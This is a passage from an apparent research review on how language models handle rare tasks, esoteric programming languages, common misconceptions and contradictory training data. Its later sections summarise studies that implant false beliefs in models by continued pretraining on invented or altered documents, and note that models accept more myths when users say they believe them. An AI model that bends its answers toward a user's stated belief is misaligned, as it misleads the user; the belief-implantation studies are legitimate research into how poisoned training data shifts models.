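These scores come from GPT-4, which is long out of date. Step-by-step prompting raised them at the time, although the same trends remained. Developers have since trained models to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests with a preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models.

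On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. Differences returned on harder tasks. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much better than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the output was. On ciphers, it rose from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

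Even when its accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes used more thinking tokens on the rare version of a task. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but the second task took far more tokens. Thinking seems to let a model use more computation to follow the rule, where earlier models relied on having seen the pattern before.

Examples from later reasoning models suggest how this happens. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on messages made of random nonsense words, so that the right answer never looked right. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its message correctly but repeatedly flagged the result as doubtful because it "does not make sense in English". Another open model, QwQ-32B, kept flagging its answers as doubtful until it ran out of tokens. R1 also failed to encode a message, despite correct intermediate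 steps. These are only a few examples from models of early 2025.

Explicit instructions can also partly make up for rarity. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generated prompts that explain the method, including what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. With Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, accuracy improved most on the uncommon shifts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell because it often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t". A model that can run code avoids most of these difficulties, since a short program handles a shift of 12 the same way as a shift of 13.

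### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) makes a similar comparison with more realistic tools, programming languages. It tests models on 80 standard problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in the unusual languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

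Part of this gap is due to rarity. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lists 684,596 projects tagged as Python but only 11 tagged as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. But these languages are also hard by design, so comparing them with Python doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rarity. Among the rare languages, the number of projects doesn't predict the scores well.

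In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) changed only how the models worked. They set the same problems in four of the languages but let models edit files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three attempts. The table compares GPT-5.4's results in the two studies. The third column gives its best score across the first study's five prompting methods, some of which allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

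| Language | Projects on GitHub | Solved in the first study | Solved with a full workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The model had seen no more of these languages in training than before, so rarity can't have been an absolute barrier. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program that generated the code they needed. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this approach, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing generators, so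 the models needed a common language that they could already use well.

Weaker models gained much less from the same workspace. Kimi K2.5, an open model, averaged 11% across the four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems, and still solved 12 when given a written description of the generator strategy. When Sharma and colleagues gave it working Python helper code that contained no solutions, it solved 64, as many as Opus. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same help.

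## How well do models answer questions about common misconceptions?

Training data contains little text about rare programming languages but plenty about the subjects of common misconceptions, though some of it is wrong. Models from 2021 often repeated these errors. Models from 2025 reject most famous myths, but the tests are too flawed to show exactly how much models have improved.

### TruthfulQA in 2021

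*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model gives it because it is likely in the training text. They contrast this with an arithmetic error, in which GPT-3 gave 1,241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 made that error because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, so a model that learns better should make fewer such errors. But a model that predicts human text better should produce more imitative falsehoods, since people often write the false claims it would repeat.

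The researchers first wrote questions, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualified. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person who answered 250 of them with internet access scored 94%. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, where GPT-3 scored 21% and the person scored 87%.

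Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

As the mirror example shows, a small model could score well with answers that were true but uninformative. That can't fully explain why larger models scored lower, because they also did worse than smaller ones on a multiple-choice version, where empty answers earned no credit. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

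Lin and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the questions caused the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, and larger models did better on these altered questions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3, although the researchers had not used it to select the questions. These results suggest that the misconceptions themselves caused most of the errors. They also mean that the large models of 2021 did better on ordinary questions than on myths.

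From these results, Lin and colleagues predicted that making GPT-3 five times larger probably would not improve its score much. They expected larger gains from better prompts and further training, and from combining those with larger models.

### What raised the scores

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version of the test that gives a model two options, a true answer and a false one that expresses the misconception. The highest-scoring models were often the most capable ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, and the researchers thought it was probably close to human level, though they had no human score for this version.

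Later that year, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) described TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high on it to be told apart. Published scores for the newest models are scarce. On one public leaderboard, the highest score in May 2026 was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model. Much stronger models were probably near human level by early 2025, so that figure seems to reflect which models the leaderboard includes more than what the best ones can do.

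Scale is one possible reason for the rise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score for each model. Among 26 post-trained models, accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this score and 0.83 with the amount of computation used in training.

Scale seems to do more than make post-training more effective, because two studies of base models did not find the old trend. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between ability and TruthfulQA accuracy across 27 base models. Evans and colleagues also report that recent base models improve as they get larger, though they are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers.

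Lin and colleagues' prediction about scale has not held up well, at least for multiple choice. But nobody has tested it as they made it, by training a larger model on the same text. Newer base models differ from GPT-3 in training text as well as size, and that text may include several more years of articles debunking these myths.

Post-training seems to have had a separate effect. According to Evans and colleagues, base models score well below post-trained ones that do equally well on standard tests of ability. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy also rose more steeply with ability among post-trained models. Both results support the other half of the 2021 prediction, but they don't show how general the improvement is, because developers may have used TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, to guide post-training.

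The third possibility is that TruthfulQA itself was in the models' training data. Its questions and answers have been online since 2021, and *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benchmark's saturation to their inclusion in training data. It is hard to say how much of the rise in scores this explains. Repeating Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment with every copy of TruthfulQA removed could help answer that, but nobody seems to have done it.

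For misconceptions, it is also hard to distinguish a leaked test from ordinary learning. A web page that lists TruthfulQA's question about cracking knuckles with the correct answer leaks a test item, but it also corrects the myth. A model that learned from the page might reject the myth in other wordings too.

### Myths about psychology

In *Who believes more myths about humans* (2023), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick tested ChatGPT on popular psychology myths, using 48 statements from a study of psychology students. He expected it to do badly because its training text would contain many of the same myths. ChatGPT got 85% right, compared with 50% for final-year students and 41% for introductory students.

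ChatGPT wrongly accepted seven statements:

- Hypnosis causes a trance state that differs from wakefulness.
- Dreams hold symbolic meaning.
- Intelligence tests are biased against certain groups.
- Psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm.
- It is better to let out anger than to hold it in.
- If unsure of an answer in a test, stick with your first hunch.
- Students learn best when teaching matches their learning styles.

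Mollick thought ChatGPT was arguably right about some of these. For example, psychiatric labels can be stigmatising in some circumstances, and "trance" has more than one meaning. He made no such allowance for learning styles, where ChatGPT said that research supported the myth. So did 95% of the final-year students, and the first Google result at the time also promoted the myth.

ChatGPT was more likely to get a statement wrong when many students did too. On average, 81% of the final-year students were wrong about the seven statements ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 50% for the whole list. But ChatGPT did reject some very popular myths, such as the claim that subliminal messages sell products, which 83% of the students believed.

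Mollick then tested ChatGPT on 23 statements about the brain and learning. It got 87% right, compared with 68% for professional instructional designers and 65% for college instructors. It again endorsed learning styles, despite the different wording. One would expect this repeated error if the model had learned a false claim rather than guessed at a missing fact. When asked for a birthday, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong answer on each attempt.

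This was an informal test of an early chatbot. Mollick got the same results when he repeated it, but warned that different wording could change the answers.

In 2025, Koopman and Zuccon tested newer models more systematically, using the full list of 50 myths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted four of the myths (8%), while Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The two human samples, from the same student study that Mollick used, accepted 63% and 51%.

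The models' answers also depended on what the user seemed to believe. Koopman and Zuccon put either "I truly believe" or "I'm very sceptical of" before each myth. In general, models accepted the most myths after the first phrase and the fewest after the second.

The researchers then added retrieval, giving each model the best-matching passage from a general collection of web text. Llama 4's acceptance rate fell from 8% to zero. Most other rates also fell, some only slightly, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%. The user's stated belief had much less effect when the model had a passage to read. Since the passages came from the general web, some may have repeated the myth, and a collection of scientific articles might have worked better.

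In a further test, models wrote a passage for or against each myth and then read it before answering. After reading the passages against the myths, GPT-4o accepted 8% of the myths and the other models accepted none. The supporting passages raised acceptance to about 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 stayed at 4%. The models could therefore argue against myths they had accepted when asked directly. This resembles the recall failures with rare facts, except that here the model can produce the false version just as readily.

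People often ask chatbots questions that assume a myth is true, but rarely ask whether it is. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examined how models respond to real health questions that contain false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption 88% of the time but also accommodated it 73% of the time, so it must often have done both. A model can correct a mistaken belief and still give advice that depends on it. Scores on direct questions about myths may therefore overstate how well a model handles the same myths in conversation.

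How well models answer also depends on the subject. The three chatbots endorsed more autism myths than people did, so we can't assume that results on fifty famous psychology myths hold for every misconception.

### What the tests measure

All 50 statements in Koopman and Zuccon's test count as false. A program that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score, and so might a model that had only learned to distrust sweeping claims about the mind. Mollick's second test, which included true statements, gives slight evidence of this problem. ChatGPT denied the true statement that men have larger brains than women on average. Mollick suspected that the model was avoiding an embarrassing answer. A better test would mix the myths with surprising truths and measure how often the model wrongly rejects the truths.

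The comparison with people is also biased in the models' favour. Psychologists chose these myths because many people believe them, not because models get them wrong, so people are bound to do badly.

TruthfulQA was biased against GPT-3, because more than half of its questions had passed a filter that removed those GPT-3 reliably got right. Later models had different weaknesses, so the filter lowered their scores less. Part of the improvement in scores since 2021 may therefore come from how the researchers chose the questions rather than from better models.

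The answer options can also reveal the correct one. In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, several wrong answers were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could pick the option that differed. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

Evans and colleagues created the two-option version in response. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the original, and the two sets of scores were closely correlated. They took this as a sign that the extra options had not been helping models much. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores would tend to rise anyway with fewer options. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two options but only about 20% of the time with five or six.

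The answers in the new version also have features that hint at which one is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six of these features, including the number of negative words, the amount of hedging and the length. It identified the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful clue. In a test of misconceptions, the true answer is often a denial, such as "Nothing happens if you crack your knuckles."

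Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that such denials may be entirely appropriate. But they wrote 131 new pairs of answers with the clues reversed, so that the false answer was longer and had the negation and hedging. The classifier got all 131 wrong. Other classifiers, which used language models' internal representations, also did badly when trained on TruthfulQA. One based on Llama 3.2 scored 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 45% after training on 476 pairs from which the researchers had removed most of these clues.

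These results show that a system trained on TruthfulQA can learn its style instead of the facts, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots that simply answer the questions. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the 476-pair version as on the full test (rank correlation 0.915), so the clues don't seem to help some models much more than others, though they could still raise every model's score.

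Namjoo and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which a small Qwen model learned to choose between the two answers without seeing the question and reached 83% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, because a model that has learned that knuckle-cracking is harmless can identify a true sentence about it without the question.

Some of TruthfulQA's accepted answers are doubtful. Bang and colleagues examined the errors of Llama 3.1 405B on the multiple-choice version and concluded that more than 200 answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. For example, one question asks what "WIKI" stands for. The accepted answer is that it doesn't stand for anything, while Llama explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". Another accepted answer stated that recreational cannabis was illegal throughout Asia, which was untrue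 for a time after Thailand decriminalised it.

Most of these complaints concern the scoring method, which selects the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model can lose points this way because it assigns more probability to a different tone or wording. But if a quarter of the answers are in doubt, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

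A model's score can also depend on whether it follows the required answer format. In *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku scored zero on 30 TruthfulQA questions because it wrote explanations when the scoring program required single letters. Another model got 25 of the 30 right.

TruthfulQA scores correlate with general ability. If they mostly reflect that ability, a higher score may mean only that a model knows more, not that it has become better at resisting popular errors. This distinction may not matter much for predicting whether a model will reject a myth, but it matters for explaining why, because a model that knows more will also do better on obscure facts.

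### Do models do better on myths than on obscure facts?

Few models have published scores on both kinds of question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with mostly obscure answers, and reports that GPT-4o got fewer than half of them right. GPT-4o accepted 24% of the psychology myths, so it rejected at most 76%.

The gap is larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rejected up to 92% of the myths. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested a slightly later release of the model on 6,000 specialist questions from fields such as law, medicine and software. It was among the ten most accurate models, but no model scored above 39%.

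In both comparisons the model scores higher on myths, but the question formats differ. A model that knew nothing could get half of the true-or-false statements right by guessing, but it would almost never guess the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, one of the answers required in *SimpleQA Verified*. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its score on true-or-false statements is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 76% means it knows only 52% of the answers. By this measure, GPT-4o's advantage on myths almost disappears, while Gemini's 92% becomes 84%, still more than twice its highest possible score on specialist facts.

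This correction is probably too harsh for myths, because people and models don't guess at random about them. The student sample that accepted 63% of the myths did worse than chance. The formula underestimates the knowledge of anyone who resists a tempting false answer. Still, the correction shows how much of a gap can come from the format alone. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore tests models separately on generating facts and on verifying them.

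The choice of questions matters at least as much. Jackson and colleagues tried out their questions on models from many leading developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. Haas and colleagues, when choosing among similar questions, preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Near the end, they also dropped questions that all the leading models could answer, and that step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. (The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones.)

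Repeated filtering, which nobody applied to the psychology myths, can greatly lower a model's score. If a model can answer 600 of 1,000 obscure questions, and the test's makers remove 300 that every leading model gets right, the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 43% although its knowledge hasn't changed.

Filtering also makes it unsafe to assume that a hard question is a rare one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test whose questions reflect what many users want to know and whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, but it keeps only questions that were difficult for models. Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience selects questions by counting the documents that cover them.

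The two categories can overlap. One sample question from AA-Omniscience is about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet, but many people associate the experiment with Alvin Goldman, who made it widely known. A model that answered "Goldman" would repeat a common error among specialists, but the test would record it as a failure to recall an obscure fact.

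Tests also differ in how they score a model that declines to answer. TruthfulQA's original scoring counted "no comment" as truthful, while AA-Omniscience's accuracy score gives no credit for declining, even though the test instructs models to decline when unsure. Declining to answer would therefore make a model look better on misconceptions and worse on obscure facts.

Models have meanwhile improved quickly on obscure facts. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in November 2025 to 56% around March 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro in first place. By autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though that version had dropped questions that had become too easy. Without comparable myth scores for these models, the size of the remaining gap between myths and obscure facts is unknown, but it has narrowed considerably if they still reject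 about 92% of myths.

A fair comparison would start with pairs of questions from the same field, one about a common misconception and one about a fact that few documents mention. In medicine, for example, researchers could pair a question about whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis with one about the side effects of a rarely used drug. They would ask both in the same format, either as open questions or as a balanced mix of true and false statements, and score refusals the same way. They would choose the questions before testing any model and keep the questions off the web.

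Researchers would also need a model with a public training corpus, such as OLMo, to count the documents relevant to each question, including how many repeat the misconception and how many correct it. Otherwise, a higher score on myths could mean that the myth questions were easier. Lin and colleagues' altered questions from 2021 are the closest existing example of matched questions, but they compared misconceptions with ordinary trivia and common sense, not with rare facts.

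## When correct and false statements both circulate, which does a model learn?

Suppose 100 documents in a training corpus answer the same question, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly. The answer a model learns depends on whether the 60 incorrect answers are the same.

If the errors are scattered, with the 60 wrong documents spread evenly over six answers, each wrong answer appears only ten times and the right one is still by far the most common. If the error is shared, with all 60 documents giving the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common.

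Pretraining pushes a model towards copying these frequencies. With the usual penalty of −log *p*, the average penalty over the 100 documents is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents. The right answer should therefore get a probability of 0.4 in both cases.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks it. The software can sample, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, or always take the likeliest one. A setting called temperature allows options in between. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to total 1. The table shows how often the software gives the right answer, assuming each answer is a single token.

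| How the software picks | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |

Favouring likely answers removes errors that vary from document to document, but makes an error that many documents share more frequent. Out of 100 documents, 15 correct ones would be enough to make the right answer the most common if the rest were split evenly among six wrong answers, but 51 would be needed if the rest all gave the same wrong answer.

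A model that only counts how often each statement appears can therefore be more accurate than most of the documents it learned from, as long as the documents make different errors. But real models also use other knowledge to answer a question, and the documents they learn from differ in style and wording. The experiments below test how far counting explains what models learn.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

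Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on math problems with contradictory solutions. Each of the 5,000 problems appeared twice in the main corpus, once solved correctly and once with an error. In the scattered version, a program inserted a random mistake, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the shared version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

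Scoring the models by comparing the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution is misleading when errors are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among ten wrong ones. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its training data.

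Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and computed

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take.

A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution when the competing errors were scattered. On a second corpus, built differently, the figure was 59.4%. A simple pairwise comparison on the first corpus favored the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, which makes the preference look much stronger than it was.

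When the error was shared, the correct solution's share was 48.8%. Most of the small shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. When both solutions had the same length, the correct solution's share was 49.3%. The models thus did somewhat better than counting when errors were scattered, but no better when the error was shared.

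Larger models with a newer design (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) showed the same contrast on problems they had not trained on. They favored the correct solution about 55% to 57% of the time against scattered errors and 49% to 51% of the time against a shared error.

Models with fewer than 86 million parameters scored below 50% against scattered errors on the main corpus, and the smallest, with 3.5 million, scored 18.6%. Very small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, and adding up a dozen of these lowers the score, so the low scores don't mean that the models favoured errors. In a related experiment, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% after training on a corpus with no errors, while an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

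Even when varied errors outnumbered correct solutions in the training data, the model still gave correct solutions more probability than their frequency would predict. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, matching the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

The contrast also appeared when the models wrote solutions by always choosing the most likely token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a shared error. By the arithmetic above, even models that only copy frequencies would show a gap like this, so the gap isn't further evidence of a preference for truth.

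### What the experiment does not explain

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper made a stronger claim, that training favours correct answers because one correct rule is easier to compress than a collection of unrelated errors. Part of the evidence was that the correct solution won 79% of pairs when models were trained on two competing false rules, up from 47% with one. But its share of the total probability was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, so the increase came entirely from dividing the errors between two forms. The revised paper withdraws this evidence and keeps compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

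The revised paper suggests instead that the outcome depends on whether the model can predict the error. In one test, a single digit visible in each problem determined which of ten possible changes produced the wrong answer in the corpus. A model with 474 million parameters gave the correct solution 43.4% of the probability, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. The drop fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the model learned the arithmetic less well. The model still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong solution determined by the digit.

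The one exception among the shared errors was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. Models preferred the correct solution to this error 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% of the time at 3.5 million. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will favor an error as often as the correct solution, though Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

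Connections to other material may also help a model learn the correct answer. When Krestnikov added steps that checked results using a different kind of mathematics, correct solutions scored higher than solutions with a shared error in 60% to 71% of pairs. The paper gives only the pairwise score for this test, so the real advantage could be smaller. Still, the result suggests a difference between a false rule that nothing else contradicts and a myth that conflicts with much of what a model has learned.

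Models usually gave a shared error a higher probability than the truth when the error was more common. In a separate set of runs with 3.5-million-parameter models, each problem appeared with either a correct or a false solution. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs of correct and false solutions. This rose to 85% when 70% of solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. Comparing pairs is a fair test here because a shared error has only one form.

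If the model had copied the frequencies exactly, giving every false solution 60% and every correct one 40%, it would have preferred the false one in every pair rather than in 72% of them. The 72% figure probably reflects how unevenly such tiny models learn different problems, and it is not the probability of a false answer.

All these models are small, and most of the tests use artificial mathematics. Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. This agrees with the mathematical results for shared errors, but Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which learn from far more text and go through post-training.

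### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia and colleagues also studied 12 disputed or debunked medical claims that already circulate on the web, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. They estimated how many documents in open training corpora supported each claim.

For each claim, the researchers looked for documents that mentioned both of its key terms within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then classified up to 100 of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it, or doing neither. This separates pages that promote a claim from pages that debunk it, which a simple co-occurrence count can't do.

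The table shows half of the claims, with figures for the Dolma corpus. The middle column leaves out documents that took no side.

| Topic of the claim | Share supporting it | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy for arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | 7,000 |
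| Microchips in vaccines | 4% | 330 |

Ranking claims by the number of documents that support them gives a very different order from ranking them by the share that do. About 140 times as many documents support the claim about autism as support the one about magnet therapy, but most documents that take a side on the autism claim oppose it.

The researchers tested four general post-trained models, three of which had public training corpora. They asked about each claim in two ways. For example, they asked directly whether there was any evidence that chelation therapy, a treatment that removes metals from the body, treats cancer. They also asked how chelation therapy treats cancer, which presupposes that it does.

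The models supported the false claim in 10% of answers to direct questions and 31% of answers to questions that presupposed it. When asked directly, all four correctly answered that there was no evidence for chelation therapy as a cancer treatment. When the question assumed that it worked, Flan T5 answered outright that doctors use it for cancer, and the answers from two other models suggested that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence.

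None of the three models with public corpora denied the claims about fluoride or magnet therapy, which had the highest shares of supporting documents across the corpora. For OLMo and Alpaca, the two models that Jia and colleagues examined more closely, the share of supporting documents predicted errors better than the number did. This is expected, since a large number of supporting documents may only mean that the subject is famous, and there may be even more documents against the claim.

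The experiment is small. If each model answered each question once, 10% and 31% are about 5 and 15 answers out of 48. One of the researchers classified the answers by hand. How well known each misconception is could also explain the result, because post-training examples are more likely to deal with vaccines and autism than with magnets and arthritis. Misconceptions with a low share of supporting documents would then also tend to be the ones corrected more in post-training.

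The effect of wording fits the third kind of frequency, which is how closely a question matches the documents. A page that debunks a treatment often discusses the evidence for it, while a page that sells the treatment explains how it works. A question about how the treatment works is therefore closer to the sales page, even if debunking pages are more common overall.

True claims attract some opposition too. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles opposed it, often because they described personal experiences. A model can still learn the accepted answer from a corpus that contains some contradiction.

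### Replacing facts that a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) controlled the share of false documents in the texts they used to continue pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. This let them isolate the effect of that share, which can't be done by observing the web. The texts covered 52 well-established facts, each paired with one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. They wrote both versions in several styles, from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts.

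When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When 50% were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. When 90% or 100% were false, the rate exceeded 55% and reached about 64% in the largest model. For most proportions of false texts, roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither the correct nor the false version.

Each fact had a single false alternative, so the false statements about it all repeated the same error. When correct and false statements were equally frequent, the models probably still favored the right answer modestly, as expected of models that already knew the facts. Errors rose unevenly during training. An answer often stayed the same for a long stretch and then changed abruptly.

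Concrete, common facts shifted more towards the false version than specialised or time-specific ones did. This is hard to reconcile with a simple frequency account, because the models had presumably seen the common facts more often before. With only 52 facts, the result may depend on which false alternatives the researchers chose. The training also contained only these facts, so the figures can't be used to predict what a 10% share of false documents would do in an ordinary corpus.

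In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They normally used 40,000 documents for each claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The false answers typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, probably far fewer than the pages in the original training data that give ordinary baking temperatures. Simply counting documents across all the training data would therefore underestimate the effect of these documents, which came last and were concentrated in a short period of training.

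Prior knowledge still mattered. Blatantly false claims, such as a law of gravity that weakens with the cube of distance instead of its square, took more documents to teach and were easier to dislodge. The probability the model gave to the false option before training predicted fairly well how successful the training would be, with an R² near 0.6 on most measures. Related facts make a false claim harder to teach, as do documents that directly contradict it.

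False documents also had more effect when they agreed with one another. Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts that were vague or contradicted the invented story, then revised them in different ways. Making the drafts more consistent and direct increased the effect substantially, while making them look more realistic increased it much less. This resembles the difference between shared and scattered errors, although here the contradictions were within one false story.

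### Can a model recognise reliable text?

A model could do better than favouring the more frequent statement if it learned which documents to give more weight, possibly from their style. In Jia and colleagues' study, documents supporting disputed medical claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from research papers or medical encyclopaedias.

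Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects what a model learns from contradictory texts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, including a birth date, a university and an employer. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 on all the biographies and compared the probabilities the model gave to short statements containing details from each set.

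If only frequency mattered, the model would prefer each set of details half the time, because both sets appeared equally often. But it gave the details from newspaper-style biographies a higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons with novel-style ones and 60.7% of comparisons with social media posts. It preferred details from well-spelled text to those from poorly spelled text in 59.5% of comparisons, and favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally. The test statements were plain sentences, but the preference for newspaper style was about as strong when the researchers rewrote them in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test statements.

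In Pythia, another family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. Li and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. For some people, nine neutral biographies agreed with the first group for every one that agreed with the second. The model then also favoured the first group's details about other people, even though each of these people had only one biography from each group.

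The preference for newspaper style disappeared when neutral texts supported the newspapers and the novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. So a model can learn to give some sources more weight, depending on how often they agree with other texts. This helps if careful sources contradict the errors in careless ones. It could do harm in a field such as education, where Newton found that most recent research papers on learning styles endorsed the myth.

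Named authorities seem to matter less than style. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no clear difference in what the model learned. Replacing technical language with everyday words made the documents less effective on some measures. The two studies are compatible because Li and colleagues presented competing versions of a fact in very different styles, while changing the names cited leaves most of a document unchanged.

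### False statements in the same document

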